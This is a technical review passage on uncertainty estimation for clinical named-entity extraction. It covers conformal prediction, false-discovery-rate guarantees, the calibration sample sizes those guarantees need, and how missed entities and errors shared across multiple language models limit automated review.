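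Shetty and colleagues apply a sentence-level rate to whole reports when they say RadAnnotate could process 55% of a 10,000-report corpus automatically. If each sentence has an independent 55% chance of passing and a report has five sentences, only about 5% of reports would need no review. Difficult sentences probably cluster, so the true share may be higher, but the study doesn't measure it. The saving could still be 55% if radiologists can label isolated sentences in proportionally less time. However, the two-minute figure falls within an estimate of one to three minutes for labelling both entities and the relations between them. RadAnnotate extracts only entities, so a radiologist would still have to add the relations to every accepted report.

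The paper is also unclear about how it handles uncertain observations. According to the text, every report containing one goes to manual review because this type never reached any target. But the final results list a threshold of 0.00 for the type, which would let every such extraction pass. That value may come from the fallback to the best available threshold, if uncertain observations had their highest match score at 0.00.

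The counts also suggest that the software used the 0.00 threshold. About 26 of the 255 sentences should contain a real uncertain observation. The extractor finds 82% of these entities but also produces about as many false ones, since only 49% of its extractions of this type were correct on the full test set. Sending every sentence with such an extraction to review would probably have deferred more than the 26 or 27 items that went to review at the most lenient setting. If the software did use 0.00, it accepted extractions of its least reliable type without checking their confidence.

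Finally, the match scores are hard to reconcile with the published precision and recall. When all three come from the same counts, the match score equals 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1). For present observations at a threshold of 0.91, precision of 0.978 and recall of 0.764 give 0.75, not the 0.85 that the threshold was supposed to reach. Averaging over sentences could account for the gap, particularly if a sentence with nothing to extract counts as a perfect match. A match score of 0.919 combines false positives with missed entities, so it can't be converted into selective risk. Precision for the 140 accepted items would show what share of the accepted extractions are wrong, but Shetty and colleagues don't report it.

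## Can a threshold guarantee an error rate?

A threshold that let through 5% errors on 200 labelled extractions may let through 8% next month, even if the notes and the model stay the same, because the 200 were only a sample. Some statistical methods allow for this and attach a stated error rate to the threshold. Most of them belong to or build on conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled calibration data to set cutoffs. They work with any model and don't need its scores to be calibrated. But basic conformal prediction doesn't limit the error rate among accepted extractions, and some papers on entity extraction have confused what it does guarantee with what a hospital needs.

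### How split conformal prediction sets a cutoff

A conformal predictor returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital wants to classify strings such as "PR" and has 99 labelled examples that the model did not train on. The procedure has three steps:

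1. For each example, compute a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the correct label had a probability of 0.98, the score is 0.02.
2. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cutoff. Here n is the number of examples, α is the allowed miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.10, the position is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.80.
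3. For a new string, keep every label with a nonconformity score of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.20.

If the model gives "HER2" a 0.98 probability of being a biomarker, the prediction set contains only that label. If it gives "PR" probabilities of 0.70 for biomarker, 0.25 for treatment response and 0.05 for neither, the set contains two labels, and the hospital could send "PR" to a reviewer.

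If the new string comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling at or below the cutoff, in which case the set contains the correct label. This also holds for a bad model, but its cutoff is looser and its sets are larger.

Papers on conformal prediction call this probability coverage. This report already uses "coverage" for the share of extractions accepted without review, so "set coverage" here means the chance that a set contains the truth. If no scores are tied, set coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or between 90% and 91% in the example.

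Stricter targets require more data. With 50 examples and α = 0.01, the position is 51, which is past the end of the list, so the only valid set contains every label. A 99% target requires at least 99 examples. Campos and colleagues suggest about 1,000 for most purposes.

### What the method assumes

The argument about ranks requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one pool of notes meet this requirement, but notes written after a hospital changes its template are not exchangeable with older ones.

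Researchers should also split their data by report or by patient, because entities from one radiology report share an author, a patient and a writing style. If they shuffle all the entities before splitting them, the same reports end up in both the data used to set the cutoff and the data used to test it. The test then measures how the cutoff works on familiar reports, but a hospital needs to know how it works on new ones.

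Set coverage is also only an average across entities. If a tenth of all entities are biomarkers, the sets could miss the correct label for every biomarker, contain it for everything else, and still reach 90%. Campos and colleagues describe Mondrian conformal prediction, which computes a separate cutoff for each class so that each reaches 90%. This requires enough calibration examples for every class. No method can guarantee coverage for each note without further assumptions.

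### Why 90% set coverage can mean 14% errors

Suppose the hospital accepts an extraction when its set has exactly one label and defers the rest. With 90% coverage, 100 of 1,000 sets can omit the correct label. If 300 sets have several labels and all include the correct one, the 100 misses are all among the 700 accepted extractions, so 14% of those are wrong. If "ER" means emergency room but the model labels it a biomarker with probability 0.999, it gets a one-label set and is accepted without review.

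The hospital needs a limit on the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of accepted extractions that are wrong. Two versions of the same study show how much the two guarantees differ in practice.

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) first used cutoffs meant to retain at least 90% of correct extractions. This rule does not limit how many incorrect extractions are also retained. On drug labels, the first version reports coverage of 88.5 to 90.8% and rejection rates of 9.2 to 11.5%. The opposite ends of these ranges add up to 100%, so the rule seems to have accepted roughly the highest-scoring 90% of extractions, whatever their accuracy.

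For uncertain findings in radiology reports, only 30.5% of GPT-4.1's extractions were correct, and the rule sent 13.4% of all such extractions to review. Even if every extraction sent to review was wrong, about 65% of the accepted ones were also wrong. The first version, which Shrestha and Kim published as a book chapter, nevertheless describes rejection rates of 9 to 13% as manageable. The second version limits the FDR instead, and far more extractions go to review.

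### Drug labels and radiology reports under an FDR limit

Shrestha and Kim used GPT-4.1 to extract entities from eight sections of 1,000 drug labels approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, including sections on adverse reactions and use in children. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded each extraction from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as correct. They also used GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, to extract entities from 100 chest X-ray reports, with the same four RadGraph types as RadAnnotate. They compared these extractions with physicians' annotations. The confidence score was the geometric mean of an entity's token probabilities, and each section or entity type could have its own cutoff.

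GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident on the drug labels, where its ECE was between 0.004 and 0.055 in most sections. The exception was the section on use in children, where it was overconfident and had an ECE of 0.214. Both models were overconfident on the radiology reports, where GPT-4.1's ECE ranged from 0.102 to 0.525.

Shrestha and Kim attribute the reversal to the documents, since drug labels use standard wording and radiology reports are terse and full of hedges. The grading may also have contributed. If GPT-5-mini passed some wrong extractions, GPT-4.1 would look more accurate than it was, and so underconfident, on the documents where the study found underconfidence. Physicians' annotations follow detailed conventions that a prompted model can easily break, which would make GPT-4.1 look less accurate, and so overconfident, on the reports.

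Only 2.3% of the extractions from drug labels were wrong overall, so a single cutoff for all sections met a 5% limit on the FDR without any review. With a separate cutoff for each section, three sections needed review of 41% to 100% of their extractions. The single cutoff met the limit, even though about a quarter of the entities in the section on use in children were wrong, because the easy sections were so large. The adverse reactions section alone accounted for more than half of all entities.

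On the radiology reports, neither model could meet a 5% error limit at any cutoff. At a 10% limit, GPT-4.1 sent 59.3% of its extractions to review and Llama sent 19.6%. The two models had similar F1 scores, so the difference came mainly from how well their confidence scores separated correct extractions from incorrect ones. With a separate cutoff for each entity type, all uncertain findings went to review. That is sensible for a type with so many errors, but radiologists must then check every hedged finding.

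### Why the accepted extractions missed the target

If the FDR is limited to 10%, precision among accepted extractions should average at least 0.90. On the test data, precision was 0.876 and 0.870 for the two models, so 12 to 13% of accepted extractions were wrong. These shortfalls are small, and one test can't disprove a guarantee about an average. But Shrestha and Kim's method of choosing the cutoffs gives no reason to expect the guarantee to hold.

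They fitted each cutoff to the observed error rate on the calibration data, with no allowance for sampling error. If exactly 10% of accepted calibration extractions are wrong, the true rate is about as likely to be above 10% as below it. Trying many cutoffs and keeping the loosest one that passes makes it more likely that the true rate is too high, because that cutoff is more likely to have passed by luck.

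The theory that Shrestha and Kim cite does allow for sampling error, but it has a condition that the FDR doesn't meet. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) requires the error to be monotone, meaning it can never rise as the prediction set grows. Set coverage satisfies this, because adding a label to a set can't remove the correct one. The FDR, which is the share of errors among accepted extractions, can rise or fall as the cutoff is loosened. If one of the ten highest-scoring extractions is wrong, the error rate is 10%. Including the next ten lowers it to 5% if they are all right, and including ten more raises it to 13% if three of those are wrong.

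The condition matters because a monotone error rate crosses the limit only once. The hospital would choose too loose a cutoff only if the error rate looked too low in its sample at that crossing, and a 95% confidence bound limits the chance of this to 5%. When the error rate can cross the limit several times, a lucky sample at any of many cutoffs can lead to a bad choice. Bates and colleagues' theorem requires monotone errors, although Campos and colleagues say in their survey that the method doesn't need them. A later method, described below, removes the condition.

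### Allowing for luck

Bates and colleagues replace the observed error rate with an upper confidence bound, a value that the true rate exceeds only with a small, chosen probability. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, they recommend the exact bound from the binomial distribution. If 12 of 400 accepted extractions are wrong, the observed error rate is 3.0% and the 95% upper bound is about 4.8%. With 20 errors in 500, the observed rate is 4.0%, but the bound is about 5.8%, so the data don't support a claim that the true rate is at most 5%.

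This works for one threshold chosen in advance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, extend the approach to a search over many thresholds, without requiring monotone errors. For each threshold, they test the hypothesis that the error rate among accepted cases is above the limit. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the limit:

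p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k)

where n is the number of accepted calibration cases, k is the number of errors among them and α is the limit. The table shows invented results for a 5% limit.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.009 |
| 0.97 | 300 | 7 | 2.3% | 0.016 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 0.036 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 0.18 |
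| 0.85 | 600 | 30 | 5.0% | 0.55 |

A rule based only on the observed error rate would choose the 0.85 threshold, although a system with a true error rate of 5% would have an observed rate at least as low more than half the time. For 95% confidence, the simplest safe approach is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed 5% risk of a false claim equally among the five thresholds. Each threshold then needs a p-value of at most 0.01, and only the 0.99 threshold meets that requirement.

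Fixed sequence testing starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones in an order the hospital set beforehand, and stops at the first failure. As *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) explains, this avoids the stricter p-value cutoff that running many tests usually requires. In the table, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 each have a p-value below 0.05, and the procedure stops at 0.90. The hospital can therefore use 0.95 and accept 400 extractions, twice as many as with the Bonferroni correction.

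The procedure needs to start at a threshold that accepts enough extractions. If the strictest threshold accepts only 30, the p-value is 0.21 even when all are right, and the procedure stops before certifying any threshold. In an image-classification example, Angelopoulos and colleagues skip thresholds that accept fewer than 25 cases. That minimum is enough for the 15% limit and 90% confidence they used, but too small for a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

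### How many labelled extractions a guarantee takes

The smallest useful sample follows from the same formula. If 5% of accepted extractions are wrong, the chance that n independent ones are all right is 0.95ⁿ. This first drops below 0.05 at n = 59. So a hospital that has fixed its threshold in advance can claim an error rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence, after checking 59 accepted extractions and finding no errors. For a 1% limit, the chance is 0.99ⁿ and the number is 299. Any errors in the sample raise the requirement:

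| Errors found | Accepted extractions needed, 5% limit | Accepted extractions needed, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The hospital has to choose the sample size before it starts. If it checks 59, finds an error and continues to 93, it gets a second chance to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

Using a test that allows no errors is also risky, because good systems often fail it. A system with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting 59 out of 59 right. If the test instead uses a sample of 124 and allows up to two errors, the same system passes 87% of the time.

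These numbers assume that extractions are independent, but entities from the same note are not. If clustering halves the effective number of examples, roughly as Gurram found on receipts, a hospital would need about 118 extractions rather than 59, and about 600 rather than 299. Alternatively, it could check one randomly chosen accepted extraction from each of 59 randomly chosen notes. The guarantee would then apply to extractions drawn the same way, which weights all notes equally regardless of length.

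Guaranteeing an error rate for each entity type separately requires more data. If five types each have a 5% limit and all five claims should hold together with 95% confidence, the Bonferroni correction requires 99% confidence for each. That takes 90 error-free extractions per type, or 450 in total, before any adjustment for clustering. Rare types may not supply that many. The physicians who annotated Shrestha and Kim's 100 radiology reports marked only 88 uncertain findings in total.

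None of this labelling covers entities that the software never extracted, because they are not among the accepted extractions.

### Errors as a share of what?

The same researchers had earlier applied conformal methods to a much larger set of health records. *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data* (Kim, Foty and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 clinical visits from 898 practices with three record systems. Language models extracted the entities, and a language model judged whether they were right. According to Shrestha and Kim, the scores were so overconfident that the thresholds ended up close to the maximum.

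Kim and colleagues say that their method limits "the future expected proportion of accepted but incorrect extractions". This could mean the share of accepted extractions that are wrong, or the share of all extractions that are both accepted and wrong. The difference can be large. If the system accepts half of all extractions, and 5% of all extractions are both accepted and wrong, then 10% of the accepted extractions are wrong.

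It is easier to guarantee a limit on accepted errors as a share of all extractions than as a share of accepted extractions. The first share is monotone because a stricter threshold can only remove accepted errors, while the total number of extractions stays the same. A hospital could use such a guarantee to limit how many errors enter its database per 1,000 extractions. It would still have to divide that limit by the acceptance rate to get a limit on the error rate among accepted entries.

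A guarantee also depends on how accurately the judge identifies errors. If the judge catches only half of the real errors, a threshold certified for a 5% error rate allows a 10% rate. More calibration data from the same judge would not correct this, so people need to check a sample of the judge's decisions. Visits to the same practice resemble each other, so a claim about new practices should be based on data split by practice. All four researchers list an affiliation with RespondHealth, a company, so an independent replication would be useful.

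### Prediction sets for whole sentences

Singer, Pazdernik and Sengupta (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Named Entity Recognition via Conformal Prediction*, build sets of complete labellings of a sentence, each with a label for every word. Unlike a set of labels for one string, a complete labelling shows how the labels in the sentence fit together. Their method guarantees that the set contains the fully correct labelling with the chosen probability.

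*Uncertainty Quantification for Named Entity Recognition via Full-Sequence and Subsequence Conformal Prediction* (2026), a longer paper by the same team, illustrates this with the sentence "Sarah is from New York City". The most probable labelling, with a probability of 0.48 and so a nonconformity score of 0.52, marks "New York City" as a location but misses "Sarah". The second marks both and has a score of 0.72. With a cutoff of 0.60, the set contains the first labelling and sometimes the second, because the method makes a random draw at the boundary to avoid unnecessarily large sets. If the second is included, a reviewer can see that "Sarah" may be an entity, which a score for the extracted span "New York City" could not show. But a hospital that deferred every sentence with more than one labelling in its set would defer some of them by chance.

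The number of possible labellings grows exponentially with sentence length, so the software considers only the 100 most probable ones. If the cutoff requires more, it returns every possible labelling, which is of no use to a reviewer. In Singer and colleagues' experiments, this meant that sets were useful only for targets up to about 99% per sentence. Long sentences are harder to label entirely correctly, so the method uses separate cutoffs for each language and for five ranges of sentence length. It can also cap the number of labellings in a set, which lowers the guaranteed set coverage by a known amount. If the correct labelling falls within the cap 95% of the time, and the probability cutoff retains it in 95% of those cases, set coverage is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

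The same list of labellings gives a confidence score for each entity. The probability that "New York City" is a location is the summed probability of all labellings that mark it as one, here 0.48 + 0.28 = 0.76. This avoids choosing between the product, the minimum and the means of the piece probabilities. It requires a model that scores whole sequences, such as one with a conditional random field, and the probabilities may still be poorly calibrated.

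Singer and colleagues report that their sets reached the target on all three benchmarks, but none of the benchmarks was clinical. A model can label a discharge summary partly wrong in far more ways than it can a short sentence.

Prediction sets may help most after an extraction is deferred, because they show the reviewer which alternatives are plausible. *Act or Defer*, a study of models trained on health records, combines the two guarantees. Its method, StratCP, selects patients for immediate clinical action under a limit on the FDR and returns prediction sets for the others.

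### Chains of models

In a pipeline like BIOPSY, the final answer is right only if several models in a row are right. If each of three steps has 90% set coverage and their errors are independent, all three sets contain the truth only 73% of the time. The Bonferroni correction raises each step's coverage to 96.7%, which guarantees at least 90% overall but can produce larger sets than necessary.

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) proposes a single cutoff for the whole chain. The method takes each calibration example's highest nonconformity score across all steps and applies split conformal prediction to these maximums. If the highest score is below the cutoff, so are all the others. The reasoning is sound and needs no assumption about how errors in different steps are related.

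Kotte tested PASC on news text with a chain that found entities, linked them to a knowledge base and assigned them one of 18 types. At a 90% target, the reported coverage of the whole chain was 96.4% with PASC, 93.4% with the Bonferroni correction and 86.5% with separate cutoffs, and the average set size was the same for all three. At a 95% target, PASC and the Bonferroni correction had nearly the same coverage (96.4% and 96.5%). At an 80% target, PASC covered only 76.6%, which is below the guaranteed level.

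A more basic problem is that Kotte's formulas compute the nonconformity score from the probability of the label the model predicted, when they should use the probability of the correct label. A step therefore counts as covered when the model is confident enough, whether or not its label is correct. By this definition, the 96.4% is the share of sentences in which all three models were confident, much like the share of extractions accepted in Shrestha and Kim's first version.

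This would also explain why the reported coverage, surprisingly, rose to 100% on unfamiliar text (tweets and Wikipedia articles) when the cutoffs were set on news. The system more likely accepted everything than produced sets that always contained the correct answer.

The method could still be useful for clinical pipelines if the scores used the correct answer at every step. For BIOPSY, experts would have to label the biomarker, its link to a mutation and the trial's requirement in each calibration text. Claiming an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence would require at least 59 such texts, even if the pipeline got every one right.

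## What about missed entities and errors that several models share?

An entity that the classifier labels O has no confidence score, so it never enters the review queue. Suppose a set of notes mentions 100 biomarkers and the software extracts 95 spans, 85 of them correct. A stricter threshold sends more of the 95 spans to a reviewer, who can remove the 10 false ones. Even if the reviewer checks all 95, the other 15 biomarkers are still missing.

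Models can miss ordinary entities. In *Cross- & multi-lingual medication detection*, most of the drug mentions that a multilingual model missed were plain drug names, such as "lisinopril" and "avelumab". Some may never have appeared in the training data.

Software can also drop text before it reaches the extractor. *A Large Language Model Based Pipeline for Review of Systems Entity Recognition* (2025) describes a note in which a section-finding program captured only part of the symptom checklist, so 15 entities went undetected. The extractor never processed the rest of the checklist, so it produced no probabilities that could have flagged the missed entities.

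### Checking the words labelled O

A token classifier gives every token an O probability, so a hospital can ask reviewers to check untagged words where this probability is low. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) uses a similar idea to find mistakes in human labels, ranking sentences by their lowest-scoring token. A sentence's average score can stay high even when one token scores poorly. For example, if one word in a 30-word sentence has an O probability of 0.55 and the rest have 0.999, the mean is 0.984.

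The amount of extra review depends on how many correct O labels also have low scores. Suppose each note has four untagged words below the cutoff, the extractor misses one entity in every five notes, and half of the missed entities fall below the cutoff. Reviewers would check 40 words for each entity they recover. Words next to real entities are a likely source of false alarms, because the "semantic pull" that Jiwani and colleagues describe lowers their O probability.

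This check can't find entities that the classifier misses with high confidence. If "met" is nearly always a verb in the training notes, the classifier may label a mention of the MET gene as O with a probability of 0.999, which is the "ER" error in reverse. The check also can't be used with language models that list entities, because they assign no O probability to the words they leave out.

### Matching against a dictionary

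The software can search a dictionary of known biomarker or drug names and send a reviewer any match that the model left untagged. This search doesn't depend on the classifier's probabilities.

Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*, tested how well word lists from GPT-4 and UMLS, a large medical vocabulary, could recover entities that a language model had missed. The lists raised reported recall from 96% to 99% on a public disease corpus and from 99% to 100% on notes from Stanford. The starting figure for the disease corpus is doubtful, because the published counts (1,269 of 1,382 entities) give 92%. The test was also easier than real use, because the synonyms appear to have been generated from the missed entities themselves, while a hospital would have to choose its search terms without knowing what the model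 had missed.

Word lists did worse as a replacement for the extractor. When Lopez and colleagues removed the NER step and used only the lists, average F1 over 13 patient variables, such as depression and liver disease, fell from 0.97 to 0.86. F1 for substance use disorder fell by 0.40. Doctors evidently describe some conditions in words that the lists don't contain.

Wide searches also return many incorrect candidates. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* matched text against a standard medical terminology. At the loosest setting, the search found 81.1% of the entities in one set of English clinical notes, or 84.7% if the software expanded abbreviations first. Precision was only 1 to 3%, or 33 to 100 candidates for each correct one. Many of these may be alternative codes for the same phrase, so a reviewer might have fewer distinct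 phrases to read. A list of a few hundred biomarker names would take much less work to check, though strings like "met" and "ER" would still produce false matches.

### BioConCal: agreement among eight language models

Another option is to run one or more additional extractors and compare their outputs. Agreement can serve as a confidence signal, and a candidate that only one model extracts may be an entity that the others missed.

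Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Agreement*, tested this with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and six open language models. Each model extracted entities such as genes, diseases and chemicals from five public biomedical corpora, with 500 documents per corpus. Matching the outputs by text, entity type and occurrence gave 23,700 candidate rows. The main results cover four corpora because the fifth lacked reliable character positions.

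Precision rose with each additional model that proposed a candidate, from 0.266 for candidates from a single model to 0.940 for those proposed by every model. But 90 of the 1,496 unanimous candidates were wrong, and the unanimous candidates included only 11.5% of the true mentions. Requiring unanimity can never find more true mentions than the weakest model, which found 28.3% on its own.

Cao and colleagues then trained a scorer called BioConCal, which uses boosted decision trees to estimate whether each candidate is correct. Its inputs include the number of models that agree, how many model families they come from, the length of the candidate, whether it contains digits or looks like an abbreviation, and the entity type. They trained it on 60% of the documents and used another 20% to choose a threshold for 95% precision. The table gives results on the remaining 20%.

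| Rule | Candidates selected | Wrong | Precision | Share of all true mentions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 models agree | 2,587 | 797 | 0.692 | 74.5% |
| At least 4 agree | 1,275 | 260 | 0.796 | 42.2% |
| At least 6 agree | 715 | 93 | 0.870 | 25.9% |
| All 8 agree | 293 | 14 | 0.952 | 11.6% |
| BioConCal | 1,340 | 82 | 0.939 | 52.3% |

BioConCal had an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.753 for the agreement count. It selected 979 more true candidates than unanimity did, but also 68 more false ones. Its precision fell slightly short of the 0.95 target, and Cao and colleagues don't claim a statistical guarantee. They intend the scores to set the order of human review, not to replace it.

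Agreement may contribute less to this result than the use of eight models suggests. Over ten random splits of the documents, the scorer selected an average of 340 candidates using only the agreement features, 870 using only the other features, and 1,321 using both, with a precision of about 0.94 or 0.95 in each case. The comparison doesn't fully separate agreement from the other features, because one of those counts how many models gave a position for the candidate. Still, it suggests that a hospital with a single extractor could gain a good deal by training a scorer on simple properties of each extraction.

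### The ceiling on any scorer

BioConCal can rank only the candidates that the panel produces. The test documents contained 2,404 true mentions, and the panel's eight models together proposed 2,124 of them, or 88.3%. Even a perfect scorer would miss the other 280. BioConCal selected 59.2% of the true candidates, so it found 0.592 × 0.883 = 52.3% of all true mentions.

Adding more language models raised this ceiling slowly. Across the four main corpora, GPT-5.5 alone found 81.2% of the mentions with a precision of 0.788. Accepting everything that any of the eight models proposed raised the share found to 88.0% but lowered precision to 0.573.

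A different kind of extractor helped more on some corpora. Cao and colleagues added BERN2, a widely used biomedical NER tool. On the gene corpus BC2GM, this raised the share of mentions that at least one source proposed from 78.5% to 93.6%. On BC5CDR, which covers chemicals and diseases and is by far the largest of the four corpora, the share rose only from 91.5% to 93.9%. A scorer trained on the combined candidates found 70.9% of the true mentions in the test documents, with a precision of 0.929.

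On BC5CDR, the panel and BERN2 often missed the same mentions. The panel missed 8.5% of the mentions and BERN2 missed 16.6%. If the misses were independent, 0.085 × 0.166 = 1.4% of the mentions would have been missed by both. The overlap was 6.1%, more than four times as many.

This makes it risky to estimate recall by comparing two extractors. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two rounds of trapping, and the same formula can be used with two extractors. The panel found 9,117 mentions, BERN2 found 8,307, and both found about 8,070. The formula estimates a total of 9,117 × 8,307 / 8,070, or about 9,385, which implies that only about 30 mentions were missed by both. The corpus contains 9,965, so both missed about 600. The formula assumes that the extractors miss mentions independently, but mentions that are hard for one are often hard for the other.

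### BioConCal on corpora it had not been trained on

Cao and colleagues also trained BioConCal on three of the main corpora and tested it on the fourth. Its ranking was still better than the agreement count's, with an average AUROC of 0.851 compared with 0.791. The threshold was again chosen for 95% precision, but it did not maintain that precision on the held-out corpus.

| Held-out corpus | Entity types missing from training | Candidates selected | Precision | Share of true candidates selected |
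|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | chemicals | 5 | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| NCBI Disease | none | 47 | 0.979 | 10.0% |
| BC2GM | genes | 280 | 0.771 | 41.5% |
| JNLPBA | DNA, RNA, cell lines, cell types | 199 | 0.889 | 16.5% |

On average, BioConCal selected 17.0% of the true candidates at a precision of 0.910. The plain agreement count selected 23.0% at a slightly lower precision of 0.893, so BioConCal had lost most of its practical advantage.

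Choosing a new threshold on documents from the held-out corpus helped when the entity type was familiar. With 25 labelled documents from NCBI Disease, the scorer selected 68% of the true candidates at a precision of 0.924. On the gene corpus, it selected only about nine candidates even with 100 labelled documents, and its average precision was 0.54. A hospital that adds a new entity type will therefore probably need to label examples of that type and retrain the scorer.

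### What "wrong" means in these corpora

A candidate counts as wrong in this benchmark if it departs from the corpus's annotation rules. For example, a model that marks "IL-2" where the annotators marked "IL-2 receptor" gets no credit. A rule-based program sorted the 90 unanimous errors and classed 66 as boundary mismatches, 13 as synonyms missing from the reference labels, seven as wrong entity types, three as possible omissions by the annotators and one as an extra repeat. No one has verified these categories. If they are right, and a hospital could accept loose boundaries and synonyms, only about eight of the 1,496 unanimous candidates would be real errors.

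Unanimous extractions from clinical notes may not be this reliable. A boundary mismatch can lose a test result, as when a model extracts "HER2" instead of "HER2 3+". The corpora consist of edited research text, which usually defines its abbreviations, but an undefined abbreviation in a clinical note, such as "admitted to ER", could mislead several models at once. The benchmark also doesn't test whether models can identify if a finding is negated or belongs to the patient.

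Reference labels for clinical data also contain errors. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, about 7.5% of the routinely recorded values used for testing disagreed with a manual review. In *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction* (2025), two medical students reread a sample of apparent errors to decide whether the model or the reference was wrong. The same check on errors that all the models share would show how many matter clinically.

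### When models agree on the wrong answer

In *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models*, Vijayaraghavan, Kawatra and colleagues (2026) used model disagreement to choose which kidney biopsy reports clinicians should review. Two small language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, filled in nine fields for each of 400 reports from Great Ormond Street Hospital.

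| Outcome | Fields | Share of 3,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2,304 | 64.0% |
| Only one right | 497 | 13.8% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 295 | 8.2% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 504 | 14.0% |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues count every field outside the top row as needing review, 36% in all. But a hospital without reference labels would see only the disagreements, which make up 22% of fields. It could not tell the 504 shared errors from correct answers, and 18% of the fields on which the models agreed would be wrong.

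The true share is probably lower. A small language model judged whether free-text answers matched, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues warn that its judgments were inconsistent for diagnoses and chronic changes. Gemma's accuracy, measured separately, was 84.3%, which implies 567 errors in total. If the table were right, Llama would have repeated almost nine in ten of them.

Larger studies outside medicine also find that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement is chance, because each question has only a few wrong options. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

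*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers when they shared characteristics, and also when they were more accurate. Replacing a panel's models with more accurate ones may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect by disagreement. Choosing models of different designs should help, as BERN2 did on genes, but in the 2025 study two models from unrelated companies gave the same answer to nearly every question that both got wrong.

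### Asking the same model again

Running one model several times takes less work than maintaining a panel. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026) prompts a model three times for each note to extract social circumstances such as housing and employment, and keeps the most common answer. This removes errors that vary from run to run but keeps those the model makes consistently. *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (2025) found high agreement across five runs of four models on ten reports, but cautions that this does not prove clinical correctness.

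Rewording the question is a somewhat stronger test. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) asked 1,664 questions in two equivalent wordings. An oncologist found clinically significant errors in 48 answers to the first wording. Only 16 pairs had one such error and one correct answer, so for at least 32 of the 48 errors, the answer to the second wording was also wrong.

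A hospital could also ask a language model to check the extracted list against the note. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) includes a second pass of this kind, with instructions to remove unsupported items and add missing ones that the text clearly supports.

Evidence from a related task suggests that the model will be better at removing false entities than at adding missed ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave language models consultation transcripts and the clinical notes written from them. They had deleted a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. The eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the intact version for 79 to 94% of additions and alterations but only 50 to 63% of omissions, where 50% is chance. Taking several votes and rewording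 the prompt did not solve the problem.

Fox and colleagues say omissions are hard to detect because they leave no text for the model to examine. Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the intact notes. A cheaper version, which did everything in a single prompt, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so both still missed most omissions.

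For biomarker extraction, this suggests replacing "is anything missing?" with a fixed set of questions, such as "does this note contain a HER2 result?" If the answer is yes but the extractor found nothing, the software can send the note to a reviewer. The questions cover only the biomarkers someone thought to include. No one appears to have tested this approach on token classifiers.

### Reading whole notes to estimate recall

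To find out how many entities all of these methods miss, people have to read notes in full, including notes from which the software extracted nothing. Checking only the extracted entities is not enough. In *A natural language processing pipeline for identifying pediatric long COVID symptoms* (Bunnell, Reedy and colleagues, 2025), eight experts reviewed 4,586 terms that the software had extracted. The resulting F1 of 0.80 measures how well the software judged whether each extracted symptom was present in the patient, but it does not account for symptoms the software never extracted.

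*Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* reports a suitable test for MiADE, a system that suggests diagnoses and symptoms for the patient's record. Two annotators labelled 50 full discharge summaries. MiADE found 295 of the 347 relevant concepts and missed 52, a recall of 85.0% (95% confidence interval 80.9 to 88.4%). A formula that treats concepts as independent gives the same interval. If clustering within summaries halved the effective sample size, the interval would widen to about 79 to 90%.

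Lopez and colleagues' expert took 57 seconds on average to record one variable from one note. At that rate, reading 50 notes for 13 variables would take about ten hours, or twice that with two annotators. Rare entities need many more notes, because if one note in 50 contains a HER2 result, a random sample of 50 notes will include only about one.

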